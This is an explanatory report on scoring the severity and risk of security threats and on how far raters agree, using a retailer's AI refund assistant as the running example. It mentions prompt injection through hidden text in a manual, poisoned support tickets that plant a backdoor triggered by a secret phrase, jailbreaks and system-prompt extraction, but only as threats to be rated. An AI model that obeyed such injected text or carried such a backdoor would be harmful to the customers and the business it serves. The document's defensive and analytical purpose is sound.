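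### CVSS and the difference between severity and risk

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports incident-response teams, gives a known software flaw a score from 0 to 10. The rater answers set questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, whether the attacker needs an account, whether another person has to do something first, and how much an attack would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. Scores of 9 and above are critical, 7 to 8.9 high, 4 to 6.9 medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 low.

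Those questions make up the Base score, which measures severity. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns against using it alone to assess risk, and the NVD, the US government's database of vulnerabilities, gives a similar warning. For instance, a flaw in the retailer's refund service might have a Base score of 9.8 because it would give an attacker full control, but the risk may still be small if only one well-guarded machine can reach the service.

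Version 4.0 makes the distinction harder to overlook. FIRST now labels a score CVSS-B if it uses only the Base questions, adds a T if the rater has also considered current threats, and adds an E if she has considered her own environment. According to the security company Rapid7 (2023), only the Base group was used in practice before, and only the organisation that runs the software can supply the other two. The full score, CVSS-BTE, comes much closer to measuring risk. A rater who skips the extra questions still gets a score that looks complete, because the calculation fills in default values.

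Version 4.0 also records damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems that an attacker can reach through it, which suits an assistant that can call a refund service. The calculation has changed too. According to CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, the answers fall into six sets of equivalent combinations, which the rater can use to look up a score in a table.

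The US government has since moved its own agencies away from ranking flaws by severity. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agency CISA ordered them to set patching priorities based on whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them (CISA, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* notes that CVSS scores had driven these priorities for years.

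### Scores for AI systems

OWASP's AI vulnerability scoring system (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS score and adds to it if the flaw is in an AI agent. OWASP reasons that the same flaw does more harm in software that can plan, remember and use tools. In version 0.8, from March 2026, the rater scores each of ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1. They cover how freely the agent acts, how powerful its tools are, whether natural language controls it, how much context it uses, how variable and how opaque its behaviour is, whether it has a memory, whether it can change identity, whether it works with other agents, and whether it can modify itself.

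addition = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + addition) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 with weak defences or none, 0.83 with partial defences, and 0.67 with strong ones.

Suppose a prompt-injection flaw in the retailer's assistant has a CVSS score of 6.0. The assistant gets full marks for autonomy, language and variability, half marks for tools, context and opacity, and zero for the other factors, for a total of 4.5. This adds 4 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 1.7, to the CVSS score, giving a final score of 7.7, which is high. With partial defences, the final score is 6.4, which is medium.

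The mitigation factor has a large effect because it multiplies the whole score. With strong defences the factor is 0.67, so no flaw can score above 6.7 or rate higher than medium, however much damage it could do. OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional figure that the project agreed on and still has to test against real deployments.

The addition also compresses scores near the top of the scale. In the first six of OWASP's worked scenarios, the CVSS scores range from 5.8 to 9.4, but the AIVSS scores range only from 8.9 to 10.0, and five of the six are rated critical. OWASP tells users to treat scores within the same band as equal, so a team that followed this advice could hardly use the scores to decide which of the six to fix first.

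In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a draft scale for the narrower problem of rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. The scale covers jailbreaks of safeguards against cyberattacks. Raters score how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do (the uplift), how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. The sum of these scores determines a level from 0 to 4. Raters may raise the level if the sum seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

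Uplift depends on what other tools exist. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, in December 2021. The jailbreak would be serious if no other tool could find the flaw at the time. The same behaviour today would score 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The scale does not account for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues that jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot poses a quite different risk from using the same jailbreak on a model that controls production systems. Its writer, a founding member of the AIVSS project, expects organisations will have to add this context themselves and most will not, as most did not with CVSS.

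### Bug bars

A bug bar is a table that lists kinds of flaw and their consequences, with a severity beside each. The rater finds the matching row and does no arithmetic. According to Shostack, Microsoft switched to a bug bar after DREAD ratings repeatedly differed from those of the system the company used for flaws that outsiders reported.

Microsoft's first classification for machine learning, by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), described types of attack but gave them no severities. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced a version with severities. That version rates prompt injection critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. The rating drops one step, to "important", if the user has to click on something. If the attacker can only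 influence the model's output, Microsoft treats this as a content problem and assesses it separately. Data poisoning is critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users, and low if it affects only the attacker.

For the retailer, hidden text in a manual that makes the assistant send out other customers' addresses would be critical. Poisoned tickets would probably be critical too, since the same model handles everybody's refunds. The table has no row for a customer who talks the assistant into refunding his own order, which is a privileged action obtained on his own behalf. Microsoft wrote its classification to protect the users of its products, but the retailer is also protecting its own money. The retailer would need to add a row, such as "makes the assistant pay out money that is not due: important below $1,000, critical above".

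A bug bar can also rule some issues out of scope in advance. Microsoft excludes system prompt extraction, although OWASP's Top 10 has a category for it. A retailer whose system prompt contains a secret refund threshold might want to keep extraction in scope.

Microsoft's bug bar for Windows also covers flaws that an attacker can combine with something the software does by design. If the combination achieves a worse result than the flaw alone, Microsoft rates the flaw by that result. Under this rule, an injection that only changes the assistant's output would be rated by the refund that the output triggers.

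### Direct estimates of probability and loss

The alternative to a scale is to estimate the quantities themselves. The best-known example in software security is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model trained on records of past attacks. Empirical Security's *Risk Model Slop* explains that a score of 0.20 means a 20% chance that someone will observe an attack on a given flaw in the next 30 days. An advantage of such predictions is that people can check them against what happens. EPSS covers only publicly catalogued software flaws, so it can't score a persuasive e-mail to the retailer's assistant.

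The retailer would have to make its own estimates. Suppose it expects 300 successful injections a year at $40 each, and puts the chance of a working backdoor at 2% a year, with a loss of $400,000. The expected annual losses are $12,000 from injections and $8,000 from a backdoor. It can compare these with the cost of a fix. A $3,000 filter that stops half of the injections would pay for itself in six months, while checking tickets at $20,000 a year would cost more than it could save on average.

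The arithmetic is valid, but the inputs may be little better than guesses. People usually do better giving a range than a single figure, and they need practice to give ranges that are wide enough.

### The objection that scores are only ranks

An ordinal scale puts things in order without fixing the distance between them. The finishing places in a race are ordinal because they don't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute. Venkataraman and Harrison say in *Prioritization of Threats Using the k/m Algebra*, a paper hosted by NIST, that DREAD scores have the same limitation. A threat that scores 8 for damage is worse than one that scores 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. They argue that comparisons and medians are meaningful on such a scale, but sums, means and products are not. The objection also applies to FMEA's risk priority number.

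One study re-ranked six threats with published DREAD scores without summing the scores. Its method first compares how many top scores each threat has, then how many of the next score down. On a three-point version of DREAD, a threat scored 3, 1, 1, 3 and 3 moved ahead of two threats scored 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, although DREAD's sums had made it medium and the other two high. On the ten-point version, a threat scored 6, 6, 7, 9 and 10 fell from fourth place to last, behind one scored 10, 2, 2, 1 and 10.

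Venkataraman and Harrison concede that they don't know which order is right. The last result is a reason to doubt their order, because one extra 10 outweighed four other answers. Their method also treats a 10 for damage as equal to a 10 for discoverability, which isn't justified if the scores are only ranks. In that case, one threat is clearly worse than another only when it scores at least as high on every question. Prompt injection scores higher than the poisoned tickets on three questions and lower on two, so we can't tell from ranks which is worse.

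Multiplying likelihood by impact can rank threats wrongly even when every rater agrees. Suppose each step on a five-point scale stands for a tenfold increase, so that likelihood 3 is a 1% chance a year and 5 is once a year, while impact 1 is $1,000 and 3 is $100,000. A threat with likelihood 5 and impact 1 has an expected loss of $1,000 a year, and so does a threat with 3 and 3. Multiplying the levels gives 5 and 9, which are low and medium in the 2026 STRIDE-AI matrix. Adding them correctly gives both threats a 6, because adding steps on a tenfold scale is the same as multiplying the amounts. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so its sum makes more sense. Most scales don't specify how much a step represents, so users can't know whether to add or multiply.

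Replacing the numbers with words does not solve the problem if a matrix still combines the ratings. For example, a two-by-two matrix might divide likelihood at 50% a year and impact at $500,000, and call a threat medium if one is high and low if neither is. It would rate a 60% chance of losing $150,000 as medium and a 40% chance of losing $350,000 as low, even though the second has the larger expected loss ($140,000, compared with $90,000).

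The risk analyst Tony Cox proved that matrices can make such errors, and the blog Eight to Late (2009) goes through the proof. The errors are worst when likelier threats do less harm, and a random ranking can then do better than the matrix. For both threats above, the likelihood as a fraction and the loss in millions of dollars add up to 0.75. If that were true of all the retailer's threats, every threat the matrix called medium would have a smaller expected loss than every threat it called low. Real threats won't fit this pattern exactly, but security threats do tend towards it, with many small frauds and a few large leaks. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than a tenth.

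Douglas Hubbard, a critic of common risk-management practice, extends the complaint to scoring methods in general, including weighted ones. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) summarises his case and attributes the methods' popularity to their ease of use. Hubbard returned to the subject with Evans in *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010).

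OWASP warns AIVSS users that the final scores are not evenly spaced and must not be averaged. But the AIVSS formula adds ten three-level ratings and multiplies the total by a difference between CVSS scores, and OWASP does not explain why those steps are any safer than averaging.

### When coarse categories are good enough

A team sorting threats needs to know which to fix before release, which can wait, and which to accept. It rarely needs to know how much worse one threat is than another. OWASP says in its Risk Rating Methodology that "low", "medium" or "high" is generally sufficient for likelihood, and that in many environments a rater can think through the factors without calculating anything. Jack Jones, who created FAIR, a method for estimating risk in money, also accepts simple ordinal ratings, but he objects to multiplying them in FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with “Risk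 Scores”*.

The rule against arithmetic may also be too strict. Larroulet Philippi argues in *On Measurement Scales* that the usual division into ordinal and equal-interval scales is too coarse, because it leaves out much of what researchers may believe about a scale. An engineer who rates one threat 9 for damage and another 3 often knows more than which is worse, even if she can't quantify the difference.

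A team can test whether its ranking depends on the gaps between scores by sorting each threat's scores from highest to lowest and comparing the lists. The DREAD scores for prompt injection are 9, 9, 8, 6 and 4, and those for the poisoned tickets are 9, 9, 5, 5 and 3. Prompt injection scores at least as high in every position, so it stays ahead whatever the gaps, as long as they are the same for all five questions. Without Discoverability, the lists are 9, 8, 6, 4 and 9, 9, 5, 5. The tickets now lead by 0.25, but the two threats tie if the team counts a 6 as a 7. Dropping Discoverability does reverse the ranking, as the table shows, but the second ranking is much less secure than the first.

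A bug bar is the better choice for routine triage. It is as quick as a matrix, involves no arithmetic, and lets two people who disagree point to the row they have in mind, but somebody has to write good rows beforehand. It also puts a rare disaster and a frequent one in the same category unless the rows mention frequency, so the retailer would still want estimates in money for a decision about a large sum.

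None of the severity scales includes the cost of the fix, which Shostack considers half of what a team needs to know. A serious flaw in a key feature may go unfixed because customers depend on the feature, while a minor one may take five minutes to repair. OWASP disagrees, saying that fixing less important risks doesn't improve the overall risk profile, even if they are cheap to fix. Shostack's position is more convincing. If a five-minute change prevents $500 of fraud a year, the team has no reason to delay it until everything higher on the list is dealt with.

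### Questions that a probabilistic model makes ambiguous

The older scales don't account for attacks that work only some of the time. Suppose a prompt injection works on the assistant one time in twenty. A rater who thinks of a single e-mail would call it hard to reproduce and give it a 2, while one who thinks of a fraudster trying all afternoon would give it a 9, because the fraudster is likely to succeed within a few dozen attempts. With a 2 instead of a 9, the threat's DREAD mean falls from 7.2 to 5.8, below that of the poisoned tickets, so two raters who know the same facts could rank the threats in opposite orders.

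The retailer would do better to ask how often the attack works per attempt and how many attempts someone can make before being stopped. Answering the first question takes many trials. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz ran each of their 50 prompts three times, but an attack that works one time in twenty has an 86% chance of failing all three times. Even after twenty failures in a row, the true success rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The tester has also tried only her own wording, while a real attacker would keep trying new wordings.

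AIVSS only partly addresses this. OWASP writes that people rating agents need to think about probability instead of exploitability, but the AIVSS formula doesn't include an attack's success rate. It includes a factor for how variable the agent's behaviour is, and more variability always raises the score, whether the attack works one time in twenty or nineteen times in twenty.

Other questions have similar problems:

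- **Damage:** The same e-mail might produce a polite refusal on most days, a $40 refund on some, and another customer's address once a year. The rater has to know whether to score the average result or the worst.
- **Affected users:** Every customer gets replies from the poisoned model, but only the fraudster's e-mails contain the secret phrase. A 9 and a 1 are both defensible, and with a 1 the tickets' DREAD mean drops from 6.2 to 4.6.
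- **Discoverability:** Prompt injection in general is public knowledge. The particular wording that works on this assistant may be known to nobody, and it may stop working after the next fine-tuning.

The facilitator can remove much of this ambiguity by writing the missing details into the question. For example, "How likely is prompt injection?" becomes "How likely is it that someone who sends 100 e-mails in a week gets at least one refund they are not owed from the current version of the model?"

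## How closely do raters agree?

Security experts who rate the same flaw or threat often disagree, and many give a different rating when they rate it again months later. Published figures for agreement range from almost zero to more than 90%, partly because the raters and tasks differ and partly because researchers use different statistics.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two of the retailer's engineers, A and B, rate ten threats from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

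| Threat | Likelihood, A | Likelihood, B | Impact, A | Impact, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted tickets create a backdoor | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| A manual carries hidden instructions | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| The supplier's model contains a backdoor | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Malware forges refund requests | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| An outsider copies the model's weights | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Someone alters a payment instruction | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
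| A reply reveals another customer's address | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| An employee deletes log entries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long e-mails slow the service | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A rival works out the fraud classifier's rules | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same rating. Here it is 80% for both likelihood and impact. But both engineers gave almost every threat a likelihood of 1, so their likelihood ratings would match most of the time even if neither could tell a likely threat from an unlikely one.

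Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement is how often the engineers would match if each shuffled her own ratings and assigned them to the threats at random. For likelihood, each engineer gave nine 1s and one 2, so they would match 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Their actual agreement was slightly lower, at 80%, which gives a kappa of −0.11. For impact, they used the whole scale, so chance agreement is only 34%, and kappa is 0.70.

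The retailer wanted to use the likelihood ratings to compare threats, but the low kappa means they give it no good reason to treat one threat as more likely than another. The ratings could still be correct, since all ten threats may really be unlikely.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators whether each of 16 threats to AI payment agents was distinct from others on a list. The annotators agreed on 15 of them, or 94%. One labelled all 16 "distinct" and the other labelled 15 that way, so the agreement expected by chance is also 94% and kappa is exactly 0.

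Percentages mislead even more when near misses count as agreement. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts graded 75 add-on skills for AI agents that do medical research. Their grades were within one rank of each other for 75% of the skills but identical for only 37%. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and corrects for chance, was 0.27. In the eSTRIDE experiment, the researchers' priorities matched one team's for 32% of threats, but random ratings would have matched about 33% of the time if both sides had used the three priority levels equally often.

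Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and copes with blanks, which is useful if the support manager declines to rate a backdoor. It compares the disagreement within each item with the disagreement among all the ratings pooled together:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The engineers' average disagreement on impact is 0.2, measured as the squared gap between two ratings. Two ratings drawn at random from all twenty would differ by an average of 1.45 on the same measure, so alpha is 0.86. For likelihood, the corresponding figures are 0.2 and 0.19, and alpha is −0.06.

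The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or random error. It is 0.87 for impact and −0.13 (effectively zero) for likelihood. Like the squared-gap version of alpha, the ICC treats the steps on the scale as equal, which is unjustified for most rating scales.

The ICC comes in several forms, and the choice can change the result a great deal. If one engineer scores every threat exactly a point higher than her colleague, the "consistency" form gives a perfect 1, while the "absolute agreement" form counts the gap against them. Researchers can also report the reliability of a single rater or of the average of k raters:

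ICC of the average = k × single-rater ICC ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × single-rater ICC)

When the single-rater ICC is only 0.1, the average of fourteen raters' ratings has an ICC of 0.61. The single-rater ICC is the relevant figure for a company that plans to ask one engineer.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of experts who rated the safety of AI responses about mental health, uses conventional cut-offs for agreement. It treats an ICC below 0.40 as poor and 0.75 or more as excellent, and an alpha of 0.80 as good and 0.67 as acceptable. These labels don't show whether the agreement is close enough for a particular decision.

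### Agreement on software flaws

Raters using CVSS, the severity score for software flaws, all answer the same fixed set of questions. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely their answers agree, using 196 people who use CVSS at work and had done so for six and a half years on average. Each rated four of eight problems using version 3.1. The researchers concentrated on three questions: where the attacker must be (Attack Vector), whether someone other than the attacker has to act (User Interaction), and whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component (Scope).

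They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which can be calculated for a single item:

Finn's coefficient = 1 − (variance of the ratings ÷ variance if raters chose every option equally often)

If 60% of raters choose one of two options and 40% choose the other, the variance is 0.24, compared with 0.25 for an even split, and the coefficient is 0.04.

| Question | Flaw | Answers | Finn's coefficient |
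|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Interception of network traffic | About 60% network, nearly 30% adjacent network | 0.75 |
| Attack Vector | Malicious content opened in Google Chrome | About 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Attack Vector | Malicious document opened in Adobe Acrobat | About 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| User Interaction | Reflected cross-site scripting | 76% required | 0.25 |
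| User Interaction | Stored cross-site scripting | 58% required | 0.02 |
| Scope | Five of the flaws | About 60% unchanged, 40% changed | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The 0.75 in the top row overstates agreement. Raters were about as divided on that flaw as on the next two, but "network" and "adjacent network" are next to each other on the scale, so the formula gives the disagreement little weight.

Scope did worst. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

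These results probably exaggerate how much CVSS users disagree overall, because Wunder and colleagues chose questions and flaws that experienced raters had already called difficult. Still, most participants said they often rated similar flaws, and two of the types headed a 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. In an earlier survey of 384 people, which used CVSS version 2 and mostly randomly chosen flaws, 38% of ratings fell in a different severity level from the official one.

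### Agreement on threats and attacks

CVSS raters judge known flaws, whereas raters in threat modelling must judge both the likelihood and the harm of events that may never happen.

In *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security Risk Assessments*, Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg (2018) had 14 researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency rate 23 threats to an invented financial company's payment software. Each participant rated all the threats twice, one to two weeks apart. One questionnaire described each threat in prose, and the other used a table with entries for the attacker, the vulnerability, the action, the asset, the incident and the consequences. Half started with the prose and half with the table.

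The researchers expected the tables to raise agreement, and they didn't. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the single-rater ICC, in its absolute-agreement form:

| | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.22 to 0.55 | 0.15 to 0.44 |
| Probability in the next year | 0.04 to 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.22 |

The tables did slightly worse on both, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. The tables also didn't make the work easier or the raters more certain. The bigger difference is that raters agreed less on probability than on severity. One person's probability ratings were very little help in predicting which threats the others considered likely.

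Part of the reason, as with the retailer's two engineers, is that there was little variation between threats for raters to agree on. Participants put 79% of their probability ratings in the two lowest bands, which together covered everything up to 5% a year. Differences within that range still matter when deciding what to fix, because a threat with a 4% chance has eight times the expected loss of an equally harmful one with a 0.5% chance.

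Ranking avoids some of these problems because a rater only has to decide which of two attacks is harder. For *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis*, Miller, Appleby and colleagues (2013) worked with the information-security arm of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. They gave 39 security experts a description of a typical government system and ten ways to attack it. The experts worked in silence and ranked the attacks by how hard each would be to carry out unnoticed. Most ranked one attack among the easiest, but across the group it received every rank from first to tenth. Nine of the ten attacks received at least eight different ranks.

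The experts came from seven professional groups, and agreement varied greatly between them. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement among rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.88 in the most consistent group and 0.33 in the least. The second figure is weaker than it looks. Five people who rank at random get a W of 0.2 on average, and the group had only five members. We can convert W into the average correlation between pairs of raters:

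average correlation = (number of raters × W − 1) ÷ (number of raters − 1)

That group's result is 0.16, compared with 0.84 for the most consistent group. In a pilot, six experts from a single organisation reached a W of 0.82, so testing only close colleagues would have overstated how closely raters agree. The average rankings of the seven groups were much more alike than the individual rankings.

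Miller, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Modelling Cyber-Security Experts' Decision Making Processes using Aggregation Operators*, describe the same exercise, with 39 experts, ten attacks and 26 security components. The later paper refers back to the earlier analysis and repeats one expert's ratings as its worked example, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence about agreement. Both predict experts' rankings of the attacks from their ratings of the components. The earlier paper used weights fixed in advance. The later one adds an evolutionary algorithm, which searches for weights that fit the experts' rankings by trying many sets and repeatedly varying the best ones.

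### Agreement on threats to AI systems

Direct measurements of rater agreement are scarce for AI systems. Besides the labelling task with two annotators, Aviv and colleagues ran a rating study. Eight people from universities and industry rated threats to a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. All eight rated the same five threats, and each also rated one of two batches of ten, so the study covered 25 threats. For each threat, they answered 11 CVSS questions and ten about the agent, such as how freely it acts. The researchers then calculated an AIVSS score and its severity band.

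Two raters' answers produced the same band 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.98. Gwet's AC2 was 0.98, but its method of estimating chance agreement keeps it high when most items fall in one category. For the retailer's likelihood ratings, the unweighted version gives 0.78, while kappa gives −0.11. Both values are correct, because the engineers mostly gave the same answer, as Gwet's statistic reflects, but kappa is low when answers do not distinguish between threats, and theirs did not.

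The eight raters agreed impressively well compared with those in the other studies, but their task was easier in several ways. They practised on two examples, and the questionnaire fixed the system's architecture for each threat. The researchers compared the bands rather than the 21 answers behind them, so two raters could answer several questions differently and still end up in the same band. The version of AIVSS they used averages the CVSS score with the agent score, which pulls results towards the middle of the scale, where the medium band is wide. The raters also didn't have to judge likelihood, because the researchers set the multiplier for known attacks themselves and assumed there were no defences. The study is therefore decent evidence that trained raters can agree on the severity of well-specified AI threats, but it doesn't show whether they would agree on the likelihood of those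 threats.

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) covers 56 attacks on language models, but three language models scored them, so it has no figure for agreement between human raters.

### The wording of the scale

Raters may disagree because they read the question differently, assume different facts, know different things, or answer differently from one day to the next. The evidence is strongest for the wording of the question, at least in CVSS.

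The best support is that agreement changed from question to question while the raters and the descriptions stayed the same. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. In the reflected kind, the victim has to click on a malicious link, and 76% of raters said the attack required user interaction. In the stored kind, the code sits on the page and runs for everyone who opens it, and only 58% said the attack required interaction, although both flaws were in the same software. According to the official examples, opening the page counts as interaction. Raters who chose "none" understood the attack but had a different idea of what "interaction" meant.

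Wunder and colleagues found the same problem with other CVSS questions. The Availability question concerns whether a service keeps running, but 57% of participants thought it also covered access to data. The guidance on Attack Vector is spread over several documents, and about 30% of participants had never read any of them. The designers of CVSS themselves had trouble settling the right answer for Scope, and version 4.0 dropped the question.

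Clearer wording can't help when a rater decides on the score first and then picks answers to fit it. One participant wanted a low score for a missing safeguard, so he arbitrarily stated that the attacker needed physical access. On a form, his answer would look like a considered judgement about the attack.

There are reasons to be cautious about blaming the wording. Wunder and colleagues blame it partly because raters' personal characteristics explained so little, but the rest could also be random error or unmeasured differences between raters. No experiment here gave one group the original CVSS questions and another group improved ones. Karlzén and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, but they changed the threat descriptions and kept the scale the same.

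### Missing facts about the system

The CVSS survey was also unlikely to find that missing facts caused disagreement, because its designers tried to avoid studying questions whose answers depend heavily on how an organisation has set up its software. Participants still answered those questions to complete a score. They complained 67 times that they lacked the context to judge the three kinds of impact, but no more than nine times about any of the three questions that the study examined.

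Threat modelling depends on this kind of context, but it often takes place before anyone has built the system. An engineer who assumes that the refund service checks the order record will rate a forged request as minor, while one who assumes it doesn't will rate it as critical, and both may be reasoning correctly. In the GCHQ exercise, the experts didn't know the software versions or patching schedules and had to assume typical ones. Miller and colleagues list missing detail as one cause of uncertainty, along with unfamiliar technology and a cautious personality, but they didn't measure how much each contributed.

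More detail doesn't always make raters agree more. In an earlier study by the Swedish group, which used broader threats, the ICC for the raters' average probability ratings was between 0.82 and 0.90. With the more specific threats used in 2018, it was between 0.46 and 0.85. Karlzén and colleagues suggest that general knowledge helps less with a specific situation, so raters have to guess more. The useful details are probably those about which raters would otherwise make different assumptions, such as whether the refund service checks the order record.

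### The rater's background

In *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), Luca Allodi and colleagues compared 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students who had specialised in security, and 19 security professionals. After an introductory lecture, everyone had 90 minutes to score 30 flaws with CVSS version 3 from short public descriptions. The researchers checked the answers against those of the committee that maintains CVSS.

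Security knowledge cut the odds of an error by 30% to 60%, depending on the question. But the professionals did no better than the security students except on User Interaction, where the professionals were wrong 28% of the time and both groups of students were wrong 45% of the time.

This measures accuracy, and raters can agree on a wrong answer. Still, high error rates usually mean disagreement. User Interaction has only two possible answers, so if two professionals make their errors independently, they will agree 0.72 × 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.28 = 60% of the time. Two students would agree 50% of the time, the same as by chance. Real pairs would agree somewhat more often, because some flaws mislead almost everybody.

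The evidence on years of experience conflicts. Allodi and colleagues found that each extra year cut the odds of an error by about 20% on two of the seven questions, but only among the 13 professionals who gave details of their careers, all of whom were new to this version of CVSS. In the larger survey by Wunder and colleagues, years of using CVSS made no difference. Consulting the official documents while scoring did help, as did knowing what they say about difficult cases. All the recorded factors together, including the raters' experience, training, tools and opinions, explained about 12% of the variation in the number of correct answers, or 6.5% after the usual adjustment for the number of factors.

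Expertise may affect agreement more for threats than for CVSS. In the Swedish experiment, the three people who rated their own expertise highest agreed better on severity than the other eleven when they used the tables. Their single-rater ICC was between 0.42 and 0.81, compared with 0.14 to 0.45 for the others. The difference is large, but the higher-expertise group had only three people, and their expertise was self-rated.

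In the GCHQ exercise, Miller and colleagues predicted how each of the four members of the most consistent group would rank the attacks, using his own ratings of the components. The predictions correlated with the actual rankings at about 0.84 to 0.86, so each expert was applying a fairly stable view of the system rather than guessing. If members of the other groups did the same, much of their disagreement would reflect real differences of belief, but the published analysis of those groups is not enough to tell whether they did.

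Raters sometimes disagree because their values differ. The three mental-health experts had a pooled single-rater ICC of 0.27 and disagreed most about the highest-stakes cases. When one gave a high score, others systematically gave low ones, because they held different views on what an AI system should try to do for a distressed person. The retailer could have a milder version of this problem. A support manager may consider a wrongly refused refund as harmful as a fraudulent one, while a fraud specialist may not count it as a harm at all. A better definition of "high impact" would reveal that disagreement but not resolve it.

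Researchers have also begun to ask whether gender, nationality or field of study affects ratings. In *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, Tuma and Mbaka (2022) planned to have half of a class of computer science students use STRIDE to find threats and the other half prioritise a ready-made list. They expected men and women to produce equivalent results but thought their risk priorities might differ. In *The Role of Diversity in Cybersecurity Risk Analysis*, Tuma and Van Der Lee (2022) proposed a broader study that would also test whether people judge an analyst's report differently depending on who seems to have written it.

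*Impact of Gender on the Evaluation of Security Decisions* (2023) reports results on that last point from 188 computer science students. Their opinions of a fictional security analyst were statistically equivalent regardless of the analyst's demographic group or their own, but gender did affect how they saw the proposed defences. Students in the 2022 experiment were to work alone, and the 2023 experiment measured individual opinions, so neither can show whether a mixed group rates threats differently from a uniform one, which a facilitator choosing participants would want to know.

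### Change within one rater

Nine months after their main survey, Wunder and colleagues asked participants to rate two of the same problems again, along with two new ones. Of the 59 who took part, 68% gave at least one of the repeated problems a different severity level than before.

| Problem | Same severity | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its software version | 21 | 5 | 6 |
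| Malicious document opened in Adobe Acrobat | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing protection for cookies | 12 | 8 | 7 |

Across all four problems, people changed 51 of their 118 ratings, or 43%. They raised 27 and lowered 24, so they weren't simply becoming stricter or more lenient over time. The participants were volunteers from the first survey and may have been keener than average, so other raters may be even less consistent.

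If raters' answers vary at random from one occasion to the next, two raters will on average agree no more often than each agrees with her own earlier answer, which for these four problems is about 57% of the time. Some of the apparent disagreement between two engineers may therefore come from each engineer's own inconsistency.

Wording may also explain part of it, since someone who can read a question in two reasonable ways may read it differently each time. Ratings were least stable for the missing cookie protection, which an attacker can't exploit by itself and which some participants thought CVSS shouldn't score.

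The retailer could check with little effort whether its raters are consistent over time. At each session, the facilitator could include two or three threats from an earlier session for which nothing relevant has changed, without showing the old ratings. If the engineers often contradict their own earlier ratings, she should rewrite the question before asking them to debate who is right.

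## How can a rater's judgements be calibrated?

Security teams use "calibration" for two practices. One is teaching raters to mean the same thing by ratings such as "high". The other is comparing a rater's stated confidence with what happened.

### Anchor examples

An anchor example is a concrete case attached to a point on a scale. For its five-point impact scale, the retailer could use these:

- **1:** A customer waits an extra day for a reply.
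- **3:** A fraudster collects 100 refunds of $40 before anyone notices.
- **5:** Strangers obtain the addresses of 10,000 customers.

A rater can compare a new threat with a known one, such as losing $4,000 to fraud, which is easier than deciding what "moderate" means. Before the session, the facilitator can have everyone rate two or three practice threats alone and then explain their ratings. If two engineers differ because only one of them counted staff time, the facilitator adds a line about it to the scale. In the study of AI payment agents by Aviv and colleagues, the raters practised on two examples and agreed closely, but because all eight practised, the study doesn't show how much the practice helped.

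Anchors can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. If the scale gives planted tickets as its example of a very unlikely attack, raters will probably call similar attacks unlikely too. They may then agree more with each other, even if fraudsters are already sending such tickets.

### Scoring a probability against the outcome

The Brier score measures how far a stated probability was from what happened:

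Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

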